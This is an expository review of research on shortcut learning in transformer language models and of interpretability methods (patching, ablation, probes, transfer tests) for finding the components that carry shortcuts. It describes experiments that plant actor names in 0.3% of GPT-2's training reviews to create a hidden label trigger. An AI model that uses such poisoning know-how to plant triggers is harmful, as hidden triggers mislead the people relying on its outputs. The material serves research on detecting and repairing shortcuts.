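# Do Shared Internal Components Carry Shortcuts in Transformer Models Across Positions and Datasets?

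## What is a shortcut, and where in a transformer could it sit?

A shortcut is a learned rule that relies on something that correlates with the right answer in training but has nothing to do with the task. Suppose a language model learns to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and one actor's name appears only in the positive ones. The model may then classify a negative review as positive because the review mentions that actor. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, created this situation with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They planted names in only 0.3% of the training reviews, yet accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% when the name of the actor associated with positive reviews replaced the original name.

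The name is the cue, meaning the feature of the input that triggers the shortcut. A cue can also be a format, a choice of words or a remark by the user. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, add cues to multiple-choice questions: the sentence "I think the answer is B", say, or an irrelevant fact about option B, or a fake earlier answer attributed to the model. They count a flip when the model answers correctly without the cue and picks the cued wrong option with it. (Nobody planted these correlations in the training data. That training rewarded the habit is an inference from the behaviour, which makes them a less clean case than the actor names.)

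Researchers knew about this problem long before current language models. A classic example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the pairs in MNLI, a standard training set for the task, in which every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. The first sentence implies the second in 2,158 of these pairs and does not in 261. A model can therefore do well by answering "yes" whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. By this rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" would wrongly imply "The doctor paid the actor". McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS around such pairs. The four models they had trained on MNLI mostly scored under 10% on the items where the rule fails, while guessing would score 50%. Newer models do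 better but still poorly on these items. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MNLI, and the models scored 39% and 45% on them, compared with at least 99% on the rest.

Image backgrounds are the other standard example. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) showed that recognition systems can detect cows on alpine pastures but miss them on a beach, and *Noise or Signal* (2020) found that classifiers can often name the object from the background alone. Larger models still have this problem. The best of the 15 vision-language models in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) scored 37.1% on questions built around such cues, though the benchmark started from questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, so they were hard by construction.

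*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally distinguishes a spurious correlation in the data from a model's use of it. Some subset of the input features is relevant to the intended task. A correlation between the target and any feature outside that subset is spurious, and a shortcut exists only once a model bases its decisions on that correlation. Which features are relevant depends on the task. For example, the water behind a bird is relevant to sorting birds by habitat but not to sorting them by their bodies.

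A model may not use a pattern that predicts the label in its training data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested ten surface patterns that predict a label in MNLI by rewriting sentences to remove each pattern and checking whether the model's prediction changed. BERT, a 2018 transformer, depended on nine of the ten, and its close relative RoBERTa depended on six. Neither depended on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it had an odds ratio of 10 in the data. So we cannot determine which shortcuts to look for inside the network by counting correlations in its training set.

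In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small fully connected network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image. The network learned the locations instead of the shapes, and its accuracy fell to chance once stars and moons could appear anywhere. They note in a footnote that a convolutional network could not, by design, have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same filters to every part of the image. A network's architecture therefore limits how far a shortcut can stay tied to one location, and transformers are a mixed case in this respect.

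### The working parts

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), each at a numbered position. For every position it keeps a vector, the residual stream, which begins as an encoding of the token. Each layer $l$ then adds two things to the vector $x^l$, the output $a^l$ of its attention heads and the output $m^l$ of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network):

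$$x^{l+1} = x^l + a^l + m^l.$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Later layers read from the running sum and add to it, but the stream does no processing itself.

Attention heads move information from one position to another. For position $i$, a head computes a score for each position up to and including $i$, turns the scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one, and writes

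$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j.$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ determine where the head attends, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues stress that these operations are separable. This matters for shortcuts because a head can attend strongly to an actor's name without copying anything relevant to the verdict.

The MLP processes each position separately. Its hidden units are the neurons, and any information they receive about other positions comes through attention.

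After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the vector at the final position with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. The resulting scores are called logits, and the token with the highest logit is the most likely next token. When the model chooses between two labels, A and B, only the difference between their logits matters. If a head or an MLP adds a vector $z$ to the final position, it directly contributes $z \cdot (W_U[A] - W_U[B])$ to that difference, where $W_U[A]$ and $W_U[B]$ are the stored vectors for the two labels. These contributions add up, apart from a rescaling step that the formula leaves out, so researchers can describe one head as pushing the answer towards "positive".

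A component is any part of the transformer that an experimenter can alter separately, such as a head, a neuron or a whole layer. A direction is a line in the space of activations along which the model encodes a piece of information. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works in 64. Two heads can write along the same direction, and one head can write along different directions for different inputs. A carrier is a component or direction whose alteration changes the cue's effect on the answer. This definition is causal, so a neuron that responds to every mention of the actor is not a carrier if switching it off doesn't change the verdict.

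### What the shared weights settle, and what they leave open

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, specifies that each layer's MLP applies the same weights at every position, though the weights differ between layers. The MLP therefore returns the same output when it receives the same vector at two positions, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) demonstrates in a few lines of code. An attention head also uses one set of matrices for the whole text. So when someone reports that the same neuron responds to a cue at position 5 and at position 50, part of the finding is true by construction, because the model has only one copy of that neuron.

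The construction leaves open whether the model still attends to the cue after the cue has moved, and whether the vector at the new position still contains the same signal.

Finding the cue depends on how the model encodes position. Vaswani and colleagues add a position vector to each token's encoding. Llama, Qwen and many other current models use rotary encoding instead, which rotates the vectors that enter the attention score by an angle proportional to their position. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, write the resulting score between an attending position $n$ and a target position $t$ as

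$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\; x_n^\top W_Q^\top R_{t-n} W_K\, x_t,$$

where $R_{t-n}$ is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the two, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's matching matrices, and $d$ is the size of the vectors it compares. Slide the cue and the answer position along together, with the same vectors at both, and the score stays put. Move the cue from the last sentence of a review to the first, and the distance changes, so the score generally changes too. How much it changes will differ from head to head. *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) found that attention scores split approximately into a part for position and a part for meaning, which would let a strong match in meaning survive a move.

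Learned absolute encodings, which GPT-2 uses, give no such guarantee. Singh and colleagues trained one-head models to copy the token a fixed number of places back, in sequences of 8 to 16 tokens. On sequences of 48 tokens, the model with rotary encodings still copied the token just before the last correctly 83% of the time. The model with learned absolute encodings managed about 7%, where guessing gives 5%. This is a toy task, and the model failed at positions it never saw in training, so a cue that moves within the trained range is a milder test.

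Even when an attention head gives the cue more weight than any other token, that weight shrinks as the text gets longer, because attention weights sum to one and every extra token takes some of the total. A weaker effect in a longer prompt is therefore poor evidence for a different mechanism.

The signal at the actor's name also depends on the preceding words, because by the second layer the name's vector includes whatever the first layer's heads have copied from them. The vector can differ depending on whether "starring" or "despite" comes before the name, and a name that opens the review has no earlier text to draw on. The same MLP weights then receive different inputs and can return different outputs. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) scored the connections between components in GPT-2 on a task of completing a sentence with the right name.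 A connection can push the answer one way at one position and the opposite way at another, so adding up its scores across positions can cancel these effects. Allowing such cancellation changed 17% of the top-ranked 1% of connections, while using a different sample of the data changed 4%. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) took connections that appeared in the circuits for two different input conditions and compared how each connection's influence was distributed across positions in the two conditions. The distributions were similar but not identical.

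### Four claims that sound alike

"The shortcut transfers" can mean at least four things, in rising order of strength:

1. The error recurs in the new setting.
2. The same components matter there.
3. Altering components chosen in the old setting removes the error in the new one.
4. The same signal inside those components does the work.

A recurring error in a model's behaviour is weak evidence about the mechanism behind it. Besides plain word overlap, McCoy and colleagues tested two narrower rules: that a sentence implies any unbroken stretch of its own words, and that it implies any complete clause inside it. Two of their models scored near zero on the traps for all three rules, which could mean a single underlying rule. This is certain for one of the models, because it has no access to word order and cannot distinguish the three rules. The other does receive word order, and its scores leave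 the question open. Even within plain word overlap, BERT got 39% correct on one type of trap and 0% on another.

To show that the same components matter across settings, researchers must intervene in each setting and compare the results. Even a good match can mislead, since two rankings may share their top heads while other components carry most of the effect. A stricter test is to choose the components in one setting and alter them in another, because the predicted effect may fail to appear. This kind of transfer also has practical value, since someone who repairs a model after finding one bad cue would like the repair to work in untested cases.

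Even a successful repair of that kind does not identify the signal. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a study of shortcuts in physics questions, found heads that mattered causally for two kinds of cue. But the directions from which a simple classifier could best read the model's sensitivity to each cue were almost perpendicular (cosine similarity 0.018), and a classifier trained on one cue did about as well as guessing on the other. This suggests that the cues have separate signals but does not prove it, because a classifier can pick up information that the model does not use. The ordering is also not strict. Many heads can write along one direction, so two cues could share a signal but reach it through different heads.

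The new setting can differ from the old one in position, dataset or cue type. A change of position moves the cue within the text but keeps the cue and the task the same. A change of dataset replaces the surrounding text and sometimes the task. If researchers train a separate model on each dataset, the weights differ too. A change of cue type replaces the cue itself, for example an actor's name with a user's opinion. The architecture doesn't require a model to use the same heads across any of these changes. A model could have one head that picks up nearby names and another that picks up distant ones.

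Separate mechanisms that happen to produce similar errors are the first alternative explanation to any claim of sharing. If an edit transfers, that is evidence against this explanation. The second alternative is harder to rule out. Every prompt in a multiple-choice test ends with the model producing an option letter at the last position, and some late heads may simply pass along whichever letter the earlier layers favour. Altering those heads would change the effect of any cue, wherever it appears, so they would look like shared carriers of a shortcut even though they help produce answers in general.

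The data from Gupta and colleagues are compatible with this. In Gemma-2-2b, the one model where they traced the path, the late heads that pass on the cue's effect also passed on the effect of three heads picked at random from the circuit's layers. They also warn that a head may attend to the cued letter only because the model is about to choose it. Their main intervention replaces a head's output with its output on the same question without the cue. This does not by itself show whether the head serves only the shortcut or answering in general, because the replacement output of a general answering head would also carry the correct letter. Disabling the head on prompts without any cue can help distinguish the two, since this should harm the answers only if the head is used for answering in general.

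## How can an experiment show that a component is shared?

Before researchers look for the component that carries a shortcut, they have to confirm that the model uses the cue. They can test this directly by changing the cue, leaving the rest of the input alone and checking whether the answer changes. An actor's name is easy to change because another name fits in the same place. Word overlap is harder to remove because it requires rewriting a sentence, and a careless rewrite can change whether the first sentence implies the second.

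In UNMASK, their study of ten surface patterns in MNLI, Ravuru and Srivastava dealt with this in two steps, beginning with a screening test on existing examples. Negation words in the second sentence, for instance, tend to go with the label "contradiction". The test takes the examples that contain such a word but have a different correct label, and measures how often the model wrongly answers "contradiction":

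$$r_{\text{present}} = P(\hat y = y_k \mid b = 1,\ y \neq y_k).$$

Here $b = 1$ means the pattern is present, $y_k$ is the label that goes with it, $y$ is the correct label and $\hat y$ is the model's answer. A pattern passes if this rate is significantly higher than the rate on examples without the pattern. All ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa. But the model could make more errors on these examples for other reasons. For example, sentences with negation could be harder in general.

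So the second step edits the cue. GPT-4o rewrote each pair to remove the pattern, a short program checked that the pattern was gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether the correct label still held. In a pair about temples in Nepal, "no one knows this construction style" became "this construction style is unknown", and the sentences still contradicted each other. The measure is the change in the model's probability for the associated label,

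$$\Delta p = p(y_k \mid \text{edited}) - p(y_k \mid \text{original}).$$

Ravuru and Srivastava counted a pattern as used if the probability fell by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired test gave $p < 0.01$. Removing word overlap lowered the probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 points. Some patterns that had passed the screening test failed this step, so screening alone would have been unreliable.

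The verdicts of "not used" are less secure. For the pattern of "always" or "every" followed by "never" or "no", which failed on both models, the probability fell by 7.4 points on average. That is well over the threshold, but only 27 edited pairs were usable, and the test had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size it found. The models may use this pattern after all. The edits also often removed several patterns at once, so each $\Delta p$ is an upper bound on what one pattern contributes. (A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits had kept the correct label.)

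When cues point to an answer option, the comparison can be cleaner. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) pairs each prompt with one that is identical except that the cue names a different wrong option. Both prompts contain an expert's opinion, so a difference in their results can't come from the presence of an opinion or the length it adds.

Input-attribution methods try to identify which words mattered by scoring each token's contribution to the prediction. Filippova and Ebert (2022), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested four of them on a BERT model that they had trained with two nonsense words, whose order determined the label. The model scored 100% on test items with these words, so a correct method should rank both words highest. The share of top-ranked tokens that were planted words was 1.00 for the best method (the size of the gradient at each token) and 0.78, 0.71 and 0.31 for the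 others. A method that works for one model may fail for another, and even a setting such as the choice of masking token can change the ranking. A perfect ranking would still identify only the words, not the components that respond to them, although Eshuijs and colleagues have built an attribution method out of attention heads.

### Methods for looking inside

Decodability, necessity and sufficiency are easy to confuse, but a signal can have any one of them without the others. A cue is decodable from an activation if a classifier can predict the cue from that activation. A component's signal is necessary for the shortcut if removing it stops the cue from changing the answer, and sufficient if inserting it changes the answer when the cue is absent.

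Suppose a positive review names an actor associated with negative reviews, and a second version replaces the actor with a neutral name. Logit attribution, the method that takes the least compute, scores a component's output $z$ by its direct contribution to the logit difference, $LD(z) = z \cdot (W_U[A] - W_U[B])$. The change in a head's $LD$ between the two reviews is its direct contribution to the effect of the actor's name, and one run per review is enough to score every component. But the method misses indirect effects. An MLP at the position of the actor's name contributes nothing directly, because the answer is predicted at another position, but later heads may depend on the MLP's output. Logit attribution also doesn't alter any component, so it can't establish that a component is necessary or sufficient.

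Activation patching does alter something. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure, which takes three forward passes in its basic form:

1. Run the model on the cued review and record the answer.
2. Run it on the neutral review and store the activations.
3. Run it on the cued review again, but overwrite one component's output with the stored one and let the later layers recompute.

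Let $m$ be the logit of the correct label minus the logit of its competitor. The restoration is then

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{cued}}}{m_{\text{uncued}} - m_{\text{cued}}},$$

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it undoes the cue's effect completely. Gupta and colleagues count answers instead: their recovery is the fraction of flips that return to the correct option. Counting answers is easier to interpret but ignores any shift too small to change the answer. The choice matters, since *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different metrics and different ways of corrupting the input can lead to different conclusions.

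Patching from the cued review into the neutral one can identify different heads than patching in the opposite direction. Suppose two heads both pass on the cue and either is enough to change the answer. Resetting one in the cued run changes nothing, because the other still works, but inserting one into the neutral run causes the error. If the model needs both heads, resetting one corrects the answer, but inserting one has no effect. Researchers who patch single heads in only one direction can therefore miss heads that carry the cue. This happened in four of the five models where Gupta and colleagues searched for a single necessary head. Disabling the best head reduced cue-following by at most one percentage point more than disabling a random head, even though resetting a group of heads together restored many answers.

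Path patching sends the patched signal only to chosen receivers, whereas an ordinary patch affects everything downstream. The rest of the model behaves as in the cued run. Path patching also takes three passes. Eshuijs and colleagues applied it twice, first to find the components that change the logits directly and then to find the earlier components that act through those. This can show whether an early MLP affects the answer through a particular head or by some other route.

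Ablation needs no matched pair of inputs, but it requires choosing a replacement for the component's output. Zero ablation inserts zeros, which the model may never produce, so any damage may come from giving later layers unusual input. Mean ablation inserts the component's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation inserts its output on another input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that these two methods remove only the information that varies across the dataset. If every prompt in the averaging set contains the same shortcut cue, the average therefore still contains the cue's signal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that resampling averages the effects of many replacements, while mean ablation measures the effect of one average activation.

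All these interventions can underestimate a component's normal effect if other components compensate for its loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that this compensation replaces about 70% of the lost contribution, which would still leave a visible effect.

Attention knockout removes a connection instead of a component. The experimenter sets the attention scores for chosen pairs of tokens to minus infinity, so their attention weights become zero. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, used it on Laya, which chooses between options that each have a name and a description. Laya scores each option from a marker token in front of it. When they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version followed the name in 67% of cases. Blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 (of 28) cut this to 16%, while accuracy with the original names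 stayed at 90%. The shortcut therefore depends on these links in these layers. They blocked every head at once, so the result doesn't show which heads are responsible.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations, such as whether the cue is present. It can show only that the property is decodable, not that the model uses it. Khan and colleagues could decode the option's name from the marker at layer 0. When they blocked the links in the middle layers, the shortcut mostly disappeared even though this early information was still there.

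To test whether the model uses what the probe reads, one can remove the probe's direction. If $v$ is a vector of length one along that direction and $h$ is the activation, the edited activation is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v.$$

In two dimensions, with $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$, the product $h \cdot v$ is 2. Subtracting $2v$ from $h$ gives $h' = (0.8, -0.6)$, which has no component along $v$. If the shortcut disappears after this edit, it depended on something along $v$. If it persists, the same information may also lie along other directions. Khan and colleagues saw no change after removing one probe direction, but their edit was weaker than a random one, so their result is little evidence that the model doesn't use that direction.

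### The transfer test

With any of these interventions, researchers can test whether two settings share components. Call the settings A and B.

1. Rank components by their effect on A and keep the top few.
2. Freeze that list.
3. Intervene on those components in B.
4. Repeat step 3 with equally many components chosen on B, and with random ones from the same layers.

The components chosen on B show how much an intervention of this size can achieve there, and the random ones show how much it achieves by accident. If $R$ is the share of flips on B that each set reverses, a natural measure of transfer is

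$$T = \frac{R_{A \to B} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{B \to B} - R_{\text{random}}}.$$

Here is an invented example. Eight heads chosen on A reverse 60 of 100 flips on B. Eight chosen on B reverse 75, and eight random heads reverse 5. Transfer is $(60-5)/(75-5) = 0.79$, so the heads chosen on A do about four fifths of what the heads chosen on B can do. Now suppose that the two sets have three heads in common. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of shared members divided by the number of distinct members:

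$$J = \frac{|S_A \cap S_B|}{|S_A \cup S_B|} = \frac{3}{13} = 0.23.$$

Transfer of 0.79 is compatible with an overlap of only 0.23. The three shared heads may produce most of the effect, or the five heads found only in the first list may have the same function as the five found only in the second. Transfer can also be poor when overlap is high. Two lists with seven of eight heads in common have an overlap of $7/9 = 0.78$, but transfer will be poor if the one missing head produces most of the effect on B.

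Overlap is still useful when compared with chance. Two random sets of eight heads from a pool of 400 would share 0.16 heads on average, so three shared heads would be very unlikely by chance, even though the Jaccard index would be only 0.23. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), which compares models before and after instruction tuning, checks this with a permutation test. Its lowest overlap for a Qwen model was 0.54, or seven shared heads out of ten, which was significantly above chance. This is evidence that similar heads rank highly in both models, but it doesn't show that altering them has similar effects. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) also found groups of heads with little overlap but a similar function. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) confusingly calls a Jaccard index, which measures only overlap, a "transfer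 coefficient".

If the heads chosen on B reverse only 8 flips and random heads reverse 5, a difference of one or two flips changes the ratio $T$ greatly, so any report of $T$ should always include the raw rates. Even in the invented example, sampling error in the figure of 60 alone would put $T$ anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.92. $T$ can also exceed 1 if the heads chosen on A happen to work better on B than the heads chosen on B. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses a related ratio for heads transplanted between fine-tuned models, with values from 0.59 to 1.19.

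Transfer from one task variant to another doesn't imply transfer in the other direction. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, chose a circuit on one variant of a task and tested how well it reproduced the model's behaviour on another, using the circuit chosen on that second variant as a baseline. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither, so testing only one direction would often give a misleading answer. One-way transfer could mean that one mechanism contains the other or that two different mechanisms partly overlap.

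The selection must use A alone because a circuit found by pooling both datasets can work on both even if its components aren't shared. In the same study, Rai and colleagues pooled arithmetic with a task of tracking which object is in which box. On a scale where 1 matches the full model, the pooled circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes. But the circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the circuit found on the boxes alone scored 0.12 on arithmetic. The pooled circuit worked on both because it contained parts of two mechanisms.

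Gupta and colleagues ran a suitable transfer test on cues. They ranked heads on three cue types, then reset the top eight on flips from the fourth, with 20 random draws of heads as a control. They had planned to compare each result with the result on the fourth cue for heads chosen using all four cues, but they hadn't stored that number, so they used the average over all cues instead. A comparison with heads chosen on the fourth cue alone would have been even stricter.

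### Controls

To show convincingly that a component is shared, an experiment needs to test it on held-out items, because a head can rank highly on a small sample partly by luck. In Gemma-2-2b, the seven heads that Gupta and colleagues selected reversed 89% of flips in the selection sample and 80% of new ones. The selection and test sets should also contain different questions. In their experiments on larger models, the same question could appear in both sets with different cues, which makes the test somewhat easier than it looks.

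Random components should match the chosen ones in number, type and layers, and one draw is not enough. In the same Gemma model, 30 random sets of seven heads reversed 4% of flips on average, but one of them reversed 29%. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, build the control into their measure of necessity,

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{random removed}} - \text{acc}_{\text{circuit removed}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{intact}}},$$

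and evaluate it on held-out items. For most of their tasks, circuits made of heads and whole MLPs did more damage when removed than random sets did. However, with one of their two selection methods, removing a task's own circuit cost only 0.7 percentage points more accuracy than removing the circuits of other tasks. With the other method, the gap was 5.4 points. Beating random components is thus a low bar. Components that the model needs for nearly everything will clear it too.

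Measuring accuracy on questions without the cue tests whether a head does more than carry a shortcut. In OLMo-2-7B, disabling the strongest head lowered cue-following from 58% to 48%, but it also lowered accuracy on questions without a cue from 100% to 83%, so this head does more than carry a shortcut. Patching can't be used for this test because, on a prompt without the cue, the stored output is the head's own output. The patch therefore changes nothing, and accuracy necessarily stays at 100%. The test requires an ablation that also removes the head's normal signal.

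Finally, an experiment should test cues that point to the correct answer. Gupta and colleagues scaled down Gemma-2-2b's attention to the sentence "I think the answer is X" to a tenth, which removed 75% of the errors that a wrong suggestion adds and 76% of the accuracy that a correct one adds. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports the same pattern for models trained to resist cues. Losing this accuracy is a real drawback when the cue is informative, as a user's suggestion can be. But an actor's name doesn't indicate whether a review is positive, so a model that has lost that shortcut should also lose the accuracy it gained when the name happened to match the correct answer.

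## How does a learned cue reach the answer?

When Eshuijs and colleagues planted actors' names in film reviews, they knew what the shortcut was before they looked for it inside the network. One name appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones. To measure how far the model relied on the names, they put into each test review the name that goes with the opposite label. Their measure, abbreviated ACAC, is the resulting drop in accuracy:

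$$\text{ACAC} = \text{acc}_{\text{original name}} - \text{acc}_{\text{opposite name}}.$$

A model that ignores the names has an ACAC of zero. With names planted in 72 of the 24,862 training reviews, ACAC was already 33 points. (This is 0.3% of the reviews, though one passage of the paper mistakenly prints 0.03%.) With names in 1% of the reviews, or about 250, the model relied on them almost completely.

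The names don't have to predict the label perfectly either. Eshuijs and colleagues still measured an ACAC of 4 points when only 80% of a name's training appearances came with its usual label (a purity of 80%).

Some effect at 80% is what one should expect from a model that fits its training data well. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, derive the size of the effect for an ideal case. They assume that the cue and the relevant content are independent once the label is fixed, and that the model's probabilities match the training distribution. The cue then adds a constant to the log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, that the rest of the text would give:

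$$\lambda = \log \frac{P(\text{name} \mid \text{positive})}{P(\text{name} \mid \text{negative})}.$$

If there are as many positive reviews as negative ones, a purity of 80% makes the ratio 4, so the name multiplies the odds of "positive" by four. If the text of a negative review alone suggests a 30% chance of being positive, the name raises the odds from 0.43 to 1.71 and the probability to 63%, so the model gets the review wrong. The name changes the prediction for every review whose text suggests a chance between 20% and 50%, but not for those below 20%. A drop of only 4 points therefore suggests that few test reviews were in that range, or that GPT-2 learned a weaker shift than the ideal one. For a perfectly pure name, the ratio's denominator is zero, so the training data don't limit how clear a review the name can override.

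### From the name to the label

The model predicts the label at the last token, while the name may be hundreds of tokens earlier, so attention has to carry the signal across, directly or in stages. Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to search backwards from the answer. They identified head 11.2, then heads 10.10 and 10.6, all in the last two of GPT-2's twelve layers (the first number is the layer, counted from zero). They then found that these heads depend on the early MLP layers at the position of the name.

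The route therefore has two stages:

1. At the name token, the early MLPs add information to the residual stream. The token's initial encoding only identifies a piece of a name, and the MLPs enrich it with a signal that later layers can turn into a label.
2. At the last token, the late heads attend to the name, copy that signal and push the logits towards the label that went with the name in training.

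Patching this route alone reproduced 57% of the name's effect in one class and 69% in the other. So it is the main route, but the remaining 43% and 31% reach the answer in some other way. Other heads may each contribute a little. The signal may also go through an intermediate token, with one head copying it from the name to a later word and another copying it from there to the end. Late MLPs may also amplify what the heads have written. This matters when comparing settings, because even if the same three heads turned up for a second cue, up to 43% of the effect could still travel through components that the two cues don't share.

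Late attention also matters for a shortcut that nobody planted. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) examines language models that answer negated prompts as if the negation weren't there. Switching off attention heads improved accuracy on negated prompts in all the models, and the layer where this worked best was always in the second half of the network. The late location alone is unsurprising, since any information about the answer has to reach the last token. The heads responsible were also largely separate from those the models needed for prompts without negation. This is more informative, because heads that simply help produce answers would have mattered for both.

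### Tracing a head's push back to a word

Knowing that head 11.2 pushes a review towards "positive" doesn't tell us which word caused it. Eshuijs and colleagues developed head-based token attribution (HTA) to find out. It uses the fact that a head's output is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, so its direct contribution to the logit difference splits into one term per token. For the last position $n$ and an earlier token $j$, the term is

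$$\text{HTA}_j = A_{nj}\,\bigl(W_O W_V\, x_j\bigr) \cdot \bigl(W_U[A] - W_U[B]\bigr).$$

The weight $A_{nj}$ is how strongly the head attends from the last token to token $j$. The vector $W_O W_V x_j$ is what the head would write if it attended only to token $j$. Its product with $W_U[A] - W_U[B]$ measures how strongly that vector pushes the output towards label A (if positive) or label B (if negative). The combined score for several heads is the sum of their individual scores.

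Here is an invented example for a negative review that contains the "positive" actor's name, with A as "positive":

| Token | Attention weight | Push at full attention | HTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| the actor's name | 0.50 | +3.0 | +1.50 |
| "the" | 0.30 | +0.1 | +0.03 |
| "dull" | 0.10 | −4.0 | −0.40 |
| all other tokens | 0.10 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The head pushes towards "positive" by 1.13 in total because of the name. Ranking the words by attention weight alone would put "the", which contributes almost nothing, above "dull". Ranking them by the middle column alone would put "dull" first, although the head barely attends to it.

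Eshuijs and colleagues found HTA effective for detecting shortcuts. Someone still has to decide which high-scoring words are irrelevant to the task, since "superb" should also get a high score in a sentiment classifier. A high score at the name could also partly reflect the words that introduce it, since the vector $x_j$ includes information from them. Like logit attribution, HTA misses indirect effects, such as those of a head that copies the name's signal to an intermediate token.

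This can be used to choose which heads to switch off. Deactivating the heads associated with the shortcut reduced ACAC from 30 points to 6. This 80% reduction is larger than the 57% and 69% from patching, but the results are compatible because switching off a head removes everything it carries, including any signal about the name that didn't come through the early MLPs. Accuracy also depends on which answer has the highest logit, so it doesn't change in proportion to the name's effect. If the name shifts the logits by 3 against correct answers that would otherwise lead by 2, reducing that shift to 1.2 removes only 60% of it but corrects every one of those answers.

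ACAC is a difference between two accuracies, so it can also fall because the first one fell. Suppose a model scores 75% on ordinary reviews and 45% with the opposite names. An ablation that lowered the first score to 51% and left the second unchanged would also take ACAC from 30 to 6, without correcting any errors. Checking accuracy on ordinary reviews distinguishes a repair from this kind of damage. Eshuijs and colleagues describe their intervention as targeted, which implies that the classifier still works on ordinary reviews. Accuracy should also hold up within each class, because removing a head that usually pushes towards one label can bias the whole classifier towards the other.

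### Does the model decide too early?

Eshuijs and colleagues interpret the heads as "making premature decisions that bypass contextual analysis" before the model has processed the whole input. This interpretation is partly right, and the HTA formula shows which part.

In one sense the decision comes late. The heads promote the label at the last token in the last two layers, after ten layers of processing, and the last token can attend to the whole review.

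What the heads copy from the name is another matter. Because GPT-2 is a causal model, whose heads never attend to later positions, the vector $x_j$ at the name can't depend on anything that comes after it, in any layer. It is identical whether the review continues "gives the performance of a lifetime" or "has never been worse". The same holds for $W_O W_V x_j$ and for the direction in which it pushes. The only factor in the formula that later text can change is the attention weight $A_{nj}$, and attention weights are never negative. So once the model has reached the name, the rest of the review can strengthen or weaken the name's direct push through a given head, but can't reverse it. (A model like BERT, in which every position attends to the whole text, has no such constraint.)

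The name's contribution is premature in that sense, but so is the contribution of every other word in a causal model, including "dull", so prematurity doesn't explain what is wrong with the shortcut. The problem is that the late heads keep giving the name weight even when the rest of the review contradicts it.

"Bypass" is also too strong. The model adds the name's contribution to whatever the text contributes through other heads and MLPs, and the text sometimes outweighs the name. With names in 0.3% of the training reviews, the model still correctly classified a third of the negative reviews that contained the "positive" actor. If the name had bypassed the analysis of the text entirely, that figure should have been near zero.

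A direct test would keep a review fixed up to and including the name, vary only the text after it, and measure the late heads' attention to the name. If the attention stays about the same whether the ending is neutral or scathing, the heads are insensitive to context, as Eshuijs and colleagues suggest. If it falls sharply when the ending is scathing, the heads do respond to context, but too weakly to prevent the errors.

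### When does training produce such a shortcut?

GPT-2 learned the names from very few examples, but transformers don't always learn a cue that predicts the label. In *Strong Correlations Induce Cause Only Predictions in Transformer Training*, Zhang, Zhang and Fang (2026) identify conditions under which ordinary training filters out spurious cues. They call this correlation crowding-out. It arises when the features that cause the label are strongly correlated with one another, and it involves two coupled processes. The weights aligned with the dominant causal direction grow quickly while the others stay small ("occupation"). The attention scores then begin to favour the causal features over the spurious ones ("crowding-out"), and the trained model relies almost exclusively on the causal features.

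The proof covers a simplified transformer trained on data from a minimal causal chain, in which the label causes the spurious cues. It also requires a "dominant-coordinate condition", which determines whether crowding-out occurs. Experiments on simulated and real data, including images and language, showed the same process.

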